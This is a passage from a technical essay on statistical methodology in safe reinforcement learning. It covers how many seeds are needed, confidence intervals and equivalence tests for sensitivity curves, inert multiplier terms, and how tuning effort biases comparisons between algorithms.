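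The loop may also reduce the variation in cost, because it pushes every run's cost back towards the limit. It may still leave the variation in return, since runs with the same cost of 25 can earn very different rewards. Oscillation can also make final costs vary. If the cost swings smoothly between 5 and 45 and each run stops at a random point in the cycle, the final costs have a standard deviation of about 14 even if the runs are otherwise alike. Averaging each run's cost over the last few cycles would remove this variation.

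It is unclear how strong the amplification is in practice. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blame the intertwined updates of Lagrangian methods for oscillation, divergence and policies so cautious that they get almost no reward, but they are describing training from recorded data. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOPID exceeded the limit by less during training than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded it. They plot a confidence interval for each method's final reward and cost, but do not analyse whether damping the multiplier also makes results vary less between runs.

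### How the interval depends on the number of runs

Let x₁, …, x_n be the results of n runs that differ only in their seeds, with average x̄. The between-run standard deviation is

s = √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1))

The average of n independent results has a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the true standard deviation that s estimates. If the results follow a normal distribution, x̄ lies within 1.96σ/√n of the true mean in 95% of experiments. But σ is unknown, and an s from a few runs is often too small. Student's t distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger factor t, which depends on n. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval is then

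t · s/√n

When two settings have n runs each, the corresponding half-width for the difference between their averages is t · s√(2/n). Here t is smaller than for a single setting because s is estimated from both groups of runs.

| Runs per setting, n | t for one setting | Half-width for one setting | Half-width for the difference between two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 s | 4.30 s |
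| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s | 2.27 s |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 s | 1.73 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s | 1.46 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s | 0.94 s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 s | 0.64 s |

Suppose the average return is 20 and the standard deviation across seeds, s, is 3. Four runs then give a 95% confidence interval of 20 ± 4.8, and the averages of two settings with four runs each must differ by at least 5.2 for a t-test to detect the difference at the 5% level. Some papers use error bars that show s instead of this interval. Others use the standard error, s/√n, which is 0.5 s for four runs, and these bars cover the true mean only about 61% of the time.

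A flatness claim needs a confidence interval for the difference that lies within ±ε. A non-significant difference is not enough, because with four runs almost any moderate difference will be non-significant. A claim that one method is more robust than another compares their drops in performance, which involves four averages. With four runs per average and the end points of the hyperparameter range fixed in advance, the confidence interval for the difference between the drops has a half-width of 2.2 s.

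Noise also makes flat curves look uneven. If five settings have the same true mean and each gets four runs, the best observed mean will exceed the worst by about 1.2 s on average, where s is the standard deviation between seeds.

### Earlier evidence from deep reinforcement learning

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical hyperparameters, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. These figures overstate how surprising the result is, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look very different by chance. The experiment still showed that five runs per algorithm, a common number at the time,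 could produce a convincing difference even when only the seeds differed.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs of the same algorithm. They first compared two groups of five seeds on HalfCheetah, both running the same implementation of DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then drew pairs of groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed results, reported a difference about 10% of the time, twice its nominal error rate. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, reported one only slightly more than 5% of the time.

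The opposite error, missing a real difference, was much more common. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG with different exploration methods. With five seeds, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that the test would miss a true difference of this size, 39% of the lower return, 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% with ten. When they ran ten seeds, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037.

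This kind of calculation relies on s, which is itself unreliable. Colas and colleagues estimate that an s from five runs is 6% too low on average, and that an s 40% too low is not unusual. In one of their examples, an underestimate that large would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot study and a stricter significance level when making many comparisons. Comparing every pair of settings in a sweep of five takes ten comparisons, so the simplest correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005.

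In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) could do far more runs because their method needed little compute. It perturbs the weights of a linear policy at random and moves towards the perturbations that earn more reward. They first evaluated it on three seeds, as was customary in the field, and it reached the target return on all six simulated walking, running and swimming tasks. With 100 randomly drawn seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on five tasks and only 20% of the time on Walker2d. At a success rate of 20%, three successes out of three would occur less than 1% of the time. A likely explanation is that they had chosen the hyperparameters on the same three seeds, which favours settings that happened to do well on those seeds. Some of the unsuccessful runs were just slow, while others settled on odd solutions,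 such as simulated humanoids that hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

Mania and colleagues also found that success rates across all the settings in their tuning grids were similar to those across the 100 seeds. They concluded that the choice of hyperparameters affects success about as much as the choice of seed. For a method like this, it would be hard to separate the two effects in a sweep with only a few runs per setting.

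Later work has confirmed that results vary between seeds and shown how they are distributed. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm for tasks with a small set of actions, on a task in which a car must climb a hill. Most agents ended with a return near −450 and a smaller group near −250, so the average of about −425 described neither group well. On another task, about 5% of runs failed badly. There is a 60% chance that ten runs include no such failure (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), which makes the average too high and the interval too narrow. Roughly twenty runs were enough to reveal the variation, and thirty to estimate the average. The t table assumes a normal distribution, so its half-widths are too small for algorithms that occasionally fail.

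### The CRAX seed study

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of the number of seeds in safe reinforcement learning directly. They trained eight baselines with 20 seeds each on all eight Level 1 tasks, the easiest versions, for 500 million steps per run. That makes 1,280 runs. The baselines are plain PPO and seven methods that take cost into account:

- PPOLag and PPOPID, the two primal-dual methods that build on PPO
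- FOCOPS
- PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight
- P3O, which raises a penalty weight while the cost is above the limit
- PPOSauté, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations
- CRPO, which alternates between improving the reward and reducing the cost

Across tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the final result fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. These percentages were calculated for each combination of task and method, then averaged over the eight methods and over reward and cost. With three seeds, the confidence bands of the learning curves overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the methods was unclear.

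The formula for the interval is not given, but the reported numbers provide some evidence of what it is. The next table works backwards from the reported 22% at five seeds, allowing for s being too low on average in small samples.

| Seeds | Reported half-width | Expected with Student's t | Expected with a fixed factor of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 135% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 41% | 27% |
| 5 | 22% | 22% | 22% |

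The fall from three seeds to five is consistent with Student's t but not with a fixed factor of 1.96. A percentile bootstrap fits even less well, because with two or three runs it returns the full range of the results, which an extra run cannot shrink. So Tomilin and colleagues probably used Student's t. The gap at two seeds is harder to explain, though the average there depends on a few extreme values. Spider Lift, where a spider-like robot must keep certain legs raised, reached 382%. Percentages become large when the mean is close to zero, and FOCOPS averaged a return of only 0.4 on this task, compared with 8.6 to 16.8 for the other methods.

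The CRAX percentages are relative to the mean, while the t table is in units of s. Dividing 22% by 1.24 gives an s of about 18% of the mean for a typical task, but s varies widely between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle and about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, which corresponds to s values of roughly 7% and 42% of the mean. The paper's main text also gives about 30% for the hardest tasks with 20 seeds. If s had stayed the same, doubling the seeds would have reduced 30% to about 20%, so either the later runs varied more or one of the two figures is imprecise. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy.

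Failures of this kind can also explain why the study's interval was unexpectedly narrower with three seeds than with 20 on Point Push and on Reacher Reach, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Suppose that 17 of 20 runs return about 100 and three return nothing. All 20 runs give a half-width of about 20% of the mean. There is a 60% chance that the first three runs include no failures. If they include none and their standard deviation is 5, their half-width is about 12% of the mean, and nothing in the three results would show that the interval is too narrow.

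Tomilin and colleagues conclude that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks, but this depends on the size of the difference that matters. Going from 5 seeds to 20 cuts the half-width of the confidence interval, calculated from the t table, from 22% to about 8% of the mean on a typical task. In the FOCOPS sweep, returns stayed within about 4% of the best for temperatures between 1 and 3. Establishing a difference of less than 4% between two settings on a single task with a standard deviation of 18% of the mean would take about 156 runs per setting, or about 26 per task if the claim concerns an average over six such tasks. A user who only wants to rule out a loss of 20% could use eight runs per setting.

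The same paper allows another check, because it reports the default settings of five methods twice, once with three seeds in a hyperparameter sweep and once with ten seeds in the main comparison. Both use 500 million steps. The returns were:

| Method | Point Goal (3 seeds, 10 seeds) | Point Push (3 seeds, 10 seeds) | Reacher Reach (3 seeds, 10 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 34.5, 34.3 | 32.1, 26.6 | 56.8, 100.2 |
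| PPOPID | 34.6, 34.0 | 20.8, 17.2 | 67.9, 89.4 |
| PPOSauté | 34.6, 33.9 | 16.6, 41.7 | 24.8, 176.6 |
| P3O | 34.5, 33.6 | 47.9, 47.7 | 31.4, 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2, 37.2 | 52.8, 64.3 | 120.7, 149.4 |

On Point Goal the two experiments agree to within 3%, but on Reacher Reach PPOLag scores 76% higher in the second experiment with nominally the same setting. All five methods score higher on Reacher Reach with ten seeds, which chance alone would not usually produce. A difference in evaluation or software may be involved, but Tomilin and colleagues do not discuss it. A gap of ten or twenty points between two settings on this task therefore means little, because scores for the same setting can differ by 43 points between experiments.

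### Three seeds against six

Some papers check how their results vary between seeds, but these checks can be much weaker than they look. Chemingui and colleagues, for example, test O3SRL, a method that trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded data and repeatedly chooses the multiplier from five values between 0 and 5, favouring the ones that have worked best so far. Their main results are averages over seeds 10, 20 and 30. To test stability, they compare these results with averages over six seeds, 10 to 60, which include the original three, and conclude that O3SRL behaves reliably under different seeds.

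The six seeds include the original three, so the two averages are bound to be similar. If A is the average of the old three and B the average of the new three, the six-seed average is (A + B)/2, and it differs from A by

(A + B)/2 − A = (B − A)/2

If results from single seeds have standard deviation s, the difference B − A between the averages of two independent groups of three seeds has standard deviation s√(2/3), or 0.82 s. The published comparison is between A and the average of all six seeds, which halves the difference and reduces its standard deviation to 0.41 s. The table gives B for four of the eight tasks, calculated as twice the six-seed average minus A. Costs are divided by the limit, so a policy is feasible if its cost is at most 1.

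| Task | Reward: 3 seeds, 6 seeds | Implied reward of new seeds | Cost: 3 seeds, 6 seeds | Implied cost of new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.33, 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.20 |
| DroneRun | 0.32, 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.80 |
| CarCircle | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.11, 0.04 | −0.03 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.23, 0.02 | −0.19 |

On AntRun, the new seeds would have earned a third of the original reward. The negative costs in the last two rows are impossible, because no step can have a cost below zero. The six-seed averages therefore cannot include the three original runs as reported. Perhaps Chemingui and colleagues retrained seeds 10, 20 and 30 and got different results, or the table contains errors. If all six runs were new, the expected discrepancy would be 0.71 s. The comparison would then be more informative than it first appears, but AntRun's reward would have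 fallen by a third on retraining.

On most of the other tasks, the rewards agree closely, and all the six-seed average costs are below the limit. However, a single run can exceed the limit even when the average does not. The three original DroneRun runs have an average cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, these figures imply that two of the policies had a cost of practically zero and the third had a cost of about 2.04, roughly twice the limit.

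## Why a flat sensitivity curve may not show robustness

A sensitivity curve can be flat even if the method is not robust to the hyperparameter. The runs may be too noisy to reveal a real slope. The hyperparameter may be inert, meaning that it has almost no influence on the computation in the tested range. Or the cost limit may not bind, so that the multiplier has no effect. The curve may no longer be flat with more runs, a wider range or another task.

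### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant difference between settings is not enough to show that performance is flat. The test must start from the assumption that the settings differ by at least ε, the smallest difference the user would care about, and the data must rule that out.

The standard equivalence test does this with two one-sided t-tests, one against a difference of ε or more and one against a difference of −ε or less. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −ε and ε. Suppose two settings have average returns of 20 and 19, the standard deviation across seeds is 3, and the user would ignore any difference below 3:

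| Runs per setting | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 | −3.1 to 5.1 | neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 20 | 0.30 | −0.6 to 2.6 | equivalence |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.3 to 1.7 | a real difference, too small to matter |

With four runs per setting, the interval extends 4.1 on either side of the observed difference, so two settings would not pass even if their observed averages were identical. If their true averages are identical, it takes about 18 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of passing. A claim about a whole curve requires every pair of settings to pass. The threshold for each pair can therefore stay at 5%, but each extra pair is another chance to fail.

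Tomilin and colleagues swept the multiplier settings of both primal-dual methods in CRAX, with three seeds per value. The defaults are the middle value tested for each gain and the lowest step size tested.

| Method and hyperparameter | Point Goal: return | Point Goal: cost | Point Push: return | Point Push: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag, step size of λ (3, 10, 30) | 34.5, 34.4, 34.1 | 24.5, 24.9, 25.0 | 32.1, 39.4, 23.7 | 25.2, 25.1, 24.9 |
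| PPOPID, K_P (1, 10, 30) | 34.8, 34.6, 34.2 | 28.3, 25.1, 25.1 | 37.4, 20.8, 30.1 | 23.5, 25.2, 25.9 |
| PPOPID, K_I (0.001, 0.01, 0.1) | 34.3, 34.6, 34.2 | 25.0, 25.1, 24.4 | 38.2, 20.8, 36.3 | 24.6, 25.2, 25.0 |

On Point Goal, the typical standard deviation between seeds is about 7% of the mean, so three runs per setting are enough to rule out a loss of more than about 13% between the ends of each return curve. On Point Push, the standard deviation is about 42% of the mean, and the 90% interval for a difference extends about 73% of the mean in each direction. The drop in return from 39.4 to 23.7 could therefore be noise. A flat curve on that task would not have shown robustness either, because the true return could still have halved.

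The K_P and K_I curves on Point Push both dip in the middle, but they share three default runs, so one low average produces both dips. The default also scored low with ten seeds (17.2), which suggests that the dip may be real, but three runs at each neighbouring value are too few to confirm it.

### Idle multipliers and inert parameters

In the earlier example with a reckless and a careful policy, raising the cost limit from 25 to 60 changes their Lagrangians to 20 + 10λ and 12 + 40λ. Both rise with λ, so the right multiplier is zero, and the update rule will bring λ to zero whatever its step size or gains. Every setting in a sweep of those hyperparameters would then run plain PPO.

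This happened on the easiest level of FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car follows a walled track. That level has no barriers, and hitting the walls incurs no safety cost. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained PPO and PPO-Lag on this level with the same three seeds. The two algorithms had identical returns on each seed, at 2.01, 0.91 and 1.95.

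The limit does not bind on two of the easiest CRAX tasks either. Unconstrained PPO has a cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway, and Tomilin and colleagues found that no method went above 25 on either task at any point in training. Yet PPOLag had a reward of only 2,793 on Humanoid Height, compared with 5,230 for PPO, although its multiplier λ starts at zero and should have stayed there. Perhaps single batches with an unusually high cost raised λ for a while, or the two implementations differ in some other way. A plot of λ during training would show whether it stayed at zero.

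Return can also be flat when the limit does bind, if meeting it reduces return only slightly. On Point Goal in CRAX, unconstrained PPO has a return of 36.6 and a cost of 100, while PPOLag has a return of 34.3 and a cost of 25. A badly set multiplier could therefore change the cost a lot and the return by only two or three points, so the cost curve is more informative here. Of the three K_P values for PPOPID, K_P = 1 gives the highest return, but its cost of 28.3 exceeds the limit of 25. At the other values in the table, the cost stays within one unit of 25. Since PPO reaches a cost of 100 on this task, the multiplier must be working at those values, which is better evidence of robustness than the flat returns.

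A sensitivity curve can be flat because the parameter has little or no effect, even on a task where the multiplier λ strongly affects training. The parameter may be a cap that λ never reaches, or a coefficient on a term much smaller than the others. It may also be switched off. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, list a "VLM cost weight" of 0.5 among their hyperparameters but note that it was inactive in every reported run. Researchers can detect such parameters by recording how much the parameter's term contributes to each update, or by widening the tested range until results get worse, with enough runs to confirm the decline.

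### What neighbouring settings add

A good defence of sweeps with few runs per point is that neighbouring settings act as extra replicates if results change smoothly along the curve. Suppose an experimenter compares two methods at five settings with four runs each, and the standard deviation across seeds is 3. At one setting, the difference between the methods has a standard error of 2.1. The average difference over the five settings has a standard error of 0.95, the same as in a comparison with 20 runs per method. If four tasks have the same spread, the average difference over all tasks and settings has a standard error of 0.47.

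The gain is much smaller for the slope of a curve. The change between the two end points has a standard error of 2.1 when estimated from those points alone. Fitting a straight line through all five points only reduces this to 1.9, because the middle points add little information about the slope. Extra settings therefore help to show that one curve lies below another but help much less to show that it is flatter, while extra tasks help with both.

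Replicates of this kind are also less independent than new runs if the experimenter reuses seeds at every setting, since lucky starting weights may help at all of them. A cautious reader could count each task only once. If two methods were equal, the chance that a particular one would come out ahead on all four tasks would be 1 in 16.

The reply holds up fairly well for Stooke and colleagues' sweep of K_I, in which proportional control improved the cost figure of merit on all four tasks when K_I was below about 0.1. K_I clearly had an effect, because high values reduced the return, and the cost limit was binding, because the penalty stayed active. Noise is the main remaining worry because each point has only four runs, but a pattern that recurs across many K_I values and four tasks is stronger evidence than any single point. The sweep gives better support for the claim that proportional control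 lowers cost during training than for the claim that it flattens the sensitivity curve.

None of this helps when the parameter has no effect. Runs at different settings are then replicates of one another, and the sweep measures only how much runs vary.

### A coefficient that barely acted

Two papers by Tetteh and Fleming, from June and September 2026, show how this can happen. In the first, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, tried to make the multiplier respond before a collision instead of after it. They used CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare camera images with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. The safe score gave the agent a reward bonus. The danger score, averaged over each training epoch as c̄, entered the multiplier update:

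λ ← λ + η₁(J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)

The default settings were η₁ = 0.035, η₂ = 0.01 and a reference level τ of 0.5. The idea was that λ would adjust before a collision if the danger score rose as the car approached a barrier.

They tested sensitivity by varying η₂ on the FormulaOne level with the densest barriers, using one seed and 50 epochs per value. They called performance "robust" for η₂ from 0.005 to 0.02, with the best result near the default. They also reported that values above 0.05 made λ oscillate and destabilised training. The caption describes the curves as illustrative pilot sweeps.

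The danger score averaged 0.624 on this level, so with the default η₂ the new term is 0.01 × 0.124 = 0.00124. Over the range they called robust, it goes from about 0.0006 to 0.0025. In September, Tetteh and Fleming compared the term with the rest of the update. Their software first adds the two parts,

g = (J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ),

and then passes g to the Adam optimiser, which turns it into a step. The median size of the cost gap, J_C − d, was 15.2, about 12,000 times as large as the default term.

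Adam makes the term matter even less. Its first step has the same size whatever the excess cost, so only the sign of g matters in the first epoch. Two runs on the MetaDrive driving simulator exceeded the cost limit by 45 and 150 in the first epoch, and in both λ went from 0.001 to 0.036. Later steps depend on running averages of g and g², but adding 0.00124 to numbers around 15 hardly changes them. If the cost gap is 15.2 in the first epoch and −10 in the second, Adam's second step is about 0.0053, and the new term changes it by about 0.000003.

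Tetteh and Fleming checked the logs of 189 runs with a positive η₂, covering 8,572 epochs. The η₂ term never exceeded 0.0049 and never reversed the sign of a non-zero cost gap. It could not have done so where costs are whole numbers averaged over at most 100 episodes, because the smallest non-zero gap is then 0.01. In four epochs the cost was exactly at the limit, so the term alone set the sign of g, though the step still depended on Adam's running averages.

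They also recalculated every λ from the recorded costs, with and without the term. The values calculated with the term matched the recorded ones to within 0.0000007. Removing the term changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run, which is small compared with the average final λ on the densest FormulaOne level, about 0.7 or 1.3 depending on the version of the method. The recalculation holds the costs fixed. In live training, even a tiny change in λ can eventually make a run diverge, but this is like changing the seed and doesn't systematically favor any value of η₂.

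The June sweep therefore came close to repeating one setting several times. The apparent optimum near 0.01 and the instability above 0.05 most likely came from differences between single runs, since even above 0.05 the term is only about 0.006.

Another reason the return in that sweep was uninformative is that it included the CLIP bonus. In September, five runs of the method averaged a return of 31.8 in training but earned 0.06 in a test without the bonus. No policy completed any of the seven stages of the route in 1,000 test episodes.

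Adam may also explain another flat result from the June paper. Tetteh and Fleming trained a version without the danger term at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and the cost over the last ten epochs averaged 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5. They took this as a sign that ordinary multiplier updates could not control the task. But if the cost is above all three limits for most of training, g is positive at every limit and Adam raises λ at a similar rate in each case. Fifty steps of about 0.035 raise λ by less than 2. This explanation is tentative because the comparison had only one run at each of the two new limits.

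### Why three runs per arm cannot settle it

The trained policies give much weaker evidence about η₂. With η₂ = 0.01, the three runs ended with costs of 53.9, 23.4 and 43.2, an average of 40.2. With η₂ = 0, the costs were 46.8, 32.4 and 42.8, an average of 40.7, though the run with a cost of 46.8 had stopped early. In June, Tetteh and Fleming described the difference as a small consistent improvement.

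An exact permutation test compared the two groups of runs. If η₂ has no effect, the labels on the six runs are arbitrary, so all 20 ways of dividing them into two groups of three are equally likely. The one-sided p-value is the share of these divisions in which the first group's average is at least as low as the observed average. Here it is 10 out of 20, or 0.50.

The most extreme possible result is that every run in one group has a lower cost than every run in the other. With three runs per group, only one of the 20 ways to divide the six runs does this. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05 in a one-sided test and 0.10 in a two-sided test, so no effect, however large, could reach p < 0.05. The one-sided minimum is 1/70 (0.014) with four runs per group and 1/252 (0.004) with five. Comparing every pair in a sweep of five settings lowers the corrected threshold to 0.005, so each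 setting needs at least five runs for even a perfect separation to be significant.

The recalculated multipliers show that η₂ is inert because they put a direct upper bound on its effect. A p-value of 0.50 from such a test does not show this.

When Tetteh and Fleming replaced CLIP with a larger version, the average cost was 26.9, which is inside the original version's 95% interval of 17.9 to 27.9. They note that this overlap does not establish equivalent safety. The interval includes costs well below the limit of 25 as well as costs above it.

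### What else changed between June and September

The two papers also disagree about where the method helps. Tetteh and Fleming tested it on three MetaDrive settings with increasing traffic and larger maps. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost is more than four times the limit, and report these catastrophe rates:

| Setting | June: PPO-Lag, CLIP method | September: PPO-Lag, CLIP method |
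|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30%, 35% | 14.0%, 32.7% |
| Medium | 41%, 26% | 26.0%, 28.0% |
| Hard | 33%, 31% | 31.6%, 19.4% |

In June they attributed the benefit on Medium to the advance warning that merging traffic gives, and the lack of benefit on Hard to hidden vehicles and a poorly regulated multiplier. By September the benefit appeared on Hard instead, and they said its cause was unresolved. The danger term cannot be the cause, because it barely changed λ. Part of the improvement may come from driving less. On Hard, 28.6% of the CLIP method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% of PPO-Lag's.

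Seeds are only one possible reason for the shift. The June evaluation used 20 episodes per run, random traffic and one simulator that kept its state between episodes. The September evaluation used 50 episodes, fixed traffic and a fresh simulator each time. The trained policies were also different, and the number of runs per method on Hard rose from five to ten. Tetteh and Fleming do not separate the effects of these changes. They also report the number of scenarios in the earlier evaluation inconsistently, as 10,000 in the June paper and 100 in the September one.

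The statistical method also changed. The June interval for the benefit on Medium, a reduction of 5 to 26 percentage points, came from resampling episodes, which treats 100 episodes from five runs as 100 independent results. A t-interval that instead treats runs as the independent units, calculated from the five catastrophe rates that Tetteh and Fleming list for each method, goes from a reduction of about 40 points to an increase of about 10. So the original evidence for Medium was weak before the protocol changed. The September interval for Hard, a reduction of 3.2 to 21.8 points, came from resampling runs.

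The size of the benefit on Hard is still uncertain. Tetteh and Fleming had a second set of runs with the same configuration, because a planned change to the method did not take effect on MetaDrive. The two sets differed in catastrophe rate by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. For the four Hard seeds that both sets used, the per-seed results give a rate of 23.0% in the first set and imply 34.5% in the second. That difference of 11.5 points is almost as large as the reported benefit of 12.2. PPO-Lag had a rate of 30.5% on the same seeds, so the CLIP method looks better than PPO-Lag in the first set and worse in the second.

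On FormulaOne, the CLIP method looked better or worse than PPO-Lag depending on which baseline it was compared with. On the level with the densest barriers, the CLIP method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. One PPO-Lag baseline had a rate of 18.3% over three runs, and another had 2.5% over two. The second baseline matches the CLIP method in using 40 update iterations on each batch of data and an initial λ of 0.001, whereas the first uses 10 iterations and an initial λ of zero. The initial λ is unlikely to explain the gap between the baselines, since Adam's first step is 35 times as large as the difference in λ. The number of iterations could matter much more, but the baselines also used different seeds.

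The reversal was already visible in the June paper, which included the matched baseline and gave rounded rates of 8% and 2%. Tetteh and Fleming discounted the result, arguing that PPO-Lag had achieved its low cost by hardly moving. But in the same test, the average return without the bonus was higher for PPO-Lag (0.10) than for the CLIP method (0.07). In September they concluded that the FormulaOne comparison was uninformative about safety.

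## How tuning effort changes the comparison

On FormulaOne, the result depended on the choice between two PPO-Lag baselines that differed in an ordinary training setting. Comparisons between algorithms therefore depend on how much effort went into choosing each one's settings. The tuning budget measures that effort as the number of settings an experimenter tries before reporting results, multiplied by the number of runs per setting. Ten settings with four runs each make a budget of 40 runs. Settings tried by hand also count, as when Stooke and colleagues chose their PID gains, but papers seldom record how many were tried.

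Tuning can make the chosen setting look better than it is, and it can bias a comparison towards whichever method was tuned more.

### Choosing the best of several noisy settings

Suppose ten settings have the same true average return, each gets four runs, and the experimenter reports the setting with the highest average. With s as the standard deviation between seeds, each average has a standard error of s/√4, or 0.5 s. The size of the overstatement follows from the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. All ten draws lie below z with probability Φ(z)¹⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, 10φ(z)Φ(z)⁹, where φ is the normal density, so its expected value is

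E[max] = ∫ z · 10φ(z)Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54

The winner's average is therefore too high by 1.54 × 0.5 s, or about 0.77 s. If the true return is 20 and s is 3, the experimenter will report about 22.3.

| Equally good settings tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Overstatement with 4 runs each | Overstatement with 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 s | 0.27 s |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 s | 0.49 s |
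| 30 | 2.04 | 1.02 s | 0.65 s |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 s | 0.79 s |

Suppose the tuned method is compared with an equally good baseline that has only one setting, also with four runs. All eleven averages come from the same distribution, so the baseline has a 1 in 11 chance of having the highest. The tuned method therefore wins 91% of the time without being any better. The expected gap between its best average and the baseline's is 0.77 s, nearly half of the 1.73 s required for significance in a t-test with four runs per group.

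Luck can affect tuning more in constrained problems because the experimenter also selects on cost. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes a grid search on speed-limit tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The search selected the policy with the highest return among those whose estimated cost was at most 25 + ε. This rule favours settings whose cost the experimenter has underestimated. If ten settings have a true cost of 28 and the estimates have a standard error of 3, each has a 16% chance of appearing to meet a limit of 25, and there is an 82% chance that at least one does. Settings that break the limit also tend to earn higher returns, so the rule is likely to pick one if it appears to meet the limit.

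### Tuning one method more than its rival

In practice, settings differ, so part of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose the settings' true averages have standard deviation τ and each estimate has standard error v. The observed averages then have standard deviation √(τ² + v²). If the true averages and the estimation errors are normally distributed, a share τ²/(τ² + v²) of the winner's observed lead over the average setting is real.

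With τ equal to s and four runs per setting, the best of ten settings appears to be 1.72 s above average, of which 1.38 s is a real improvement and 0.34 s is luck. If an equally good rival method with the same range of possible results gets only one arbitrary setting, the expected gap between the two methods is therefore 1.72 s. Running the best setting again on fresh seeds removes the 0.34 s, but only tuning the rival can remove the other 1.38 s, because it comes from having a better setting.

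Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that giving each method the same number of tuning trials can still be unfair, because methods have different hyperparameters and years of use may already have narrowed the sensible ranges for a popular method. They also note that when budgets are unequal and the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more would not change the conclusion, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

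### Fresh seeds, two stages and resampling

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how much worse a tuned result can get on new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum must swing its free end upwards, and then ran each chosen setting on ten test seeds. The table gives the negated reward, so lower is better. DEHB is an automatic search method that starts many settings on short runs and continues with the promising ones.

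| Tuning seeds | Random search: tuning, test | DEHB: tuning, test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78, 137 | 71, 341 |
| 3 | 88, 99 | 76, 381 |
| 5 | 89, 117 | 79, 465 |
| 10 | 108, 100 | 156, 465 |

DEHB found the setting with the best score of all on its tuning seed, but that setting performed almost five times worse on the test seeds. Using more tuning seeds helped random search up to a point but did not solve the problem for DEHB. Eimer and colleagues warn in particular against comparing the proposed method's results on its tuning seeds with the baselines' results on test seeds.

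Under the proposed remedy, the experimenter fixes separate sets of tuning and test seeds before any training, lists the hyperparameters and their ranges, and chooses a search method, a budget and a score. The search uses only the tuning seeds. The experimenter then trains the best-scoring setting on the test seeds, reports those results, and repeats the procedure for every baseline with the same budget. Searching ten settings with four runs each takes 40 runs per algorithm and task, and ten test runs bring the total to 50.

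Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar two-stage workflow and add a check between the stages. In the first stage, the experimenter runs every setting several times. If the best value of a hyperparameter is then at the edge of its range, the experimenter widens the range and continues the search. In the second stage, only the chosen setting of each algorithm gets further runs, enough for a confidence interval that can settle the comparison. Two extra settings and a second stage of 30 runs would bring the total in the example to 78.

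A bootstrap can estimate the overstatement without new training. It draws four results with replacement from each setting's four runs, picks the setting with the highest average, and scores that setting on its runs that were not drawn. Repeating this thousands of times shows how far the score falls and how often a different setting has the highest average. With only four runs per setting, the estimate is rough, especially if training occasionally fails. With a large pool of runs, resampling can also test the tuning procedure itself. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 10,000 simulated experiments that chose settings on a few seeds and then scored them on 250. The conclusions varied more when settings were chosen on three seeds than on 100.

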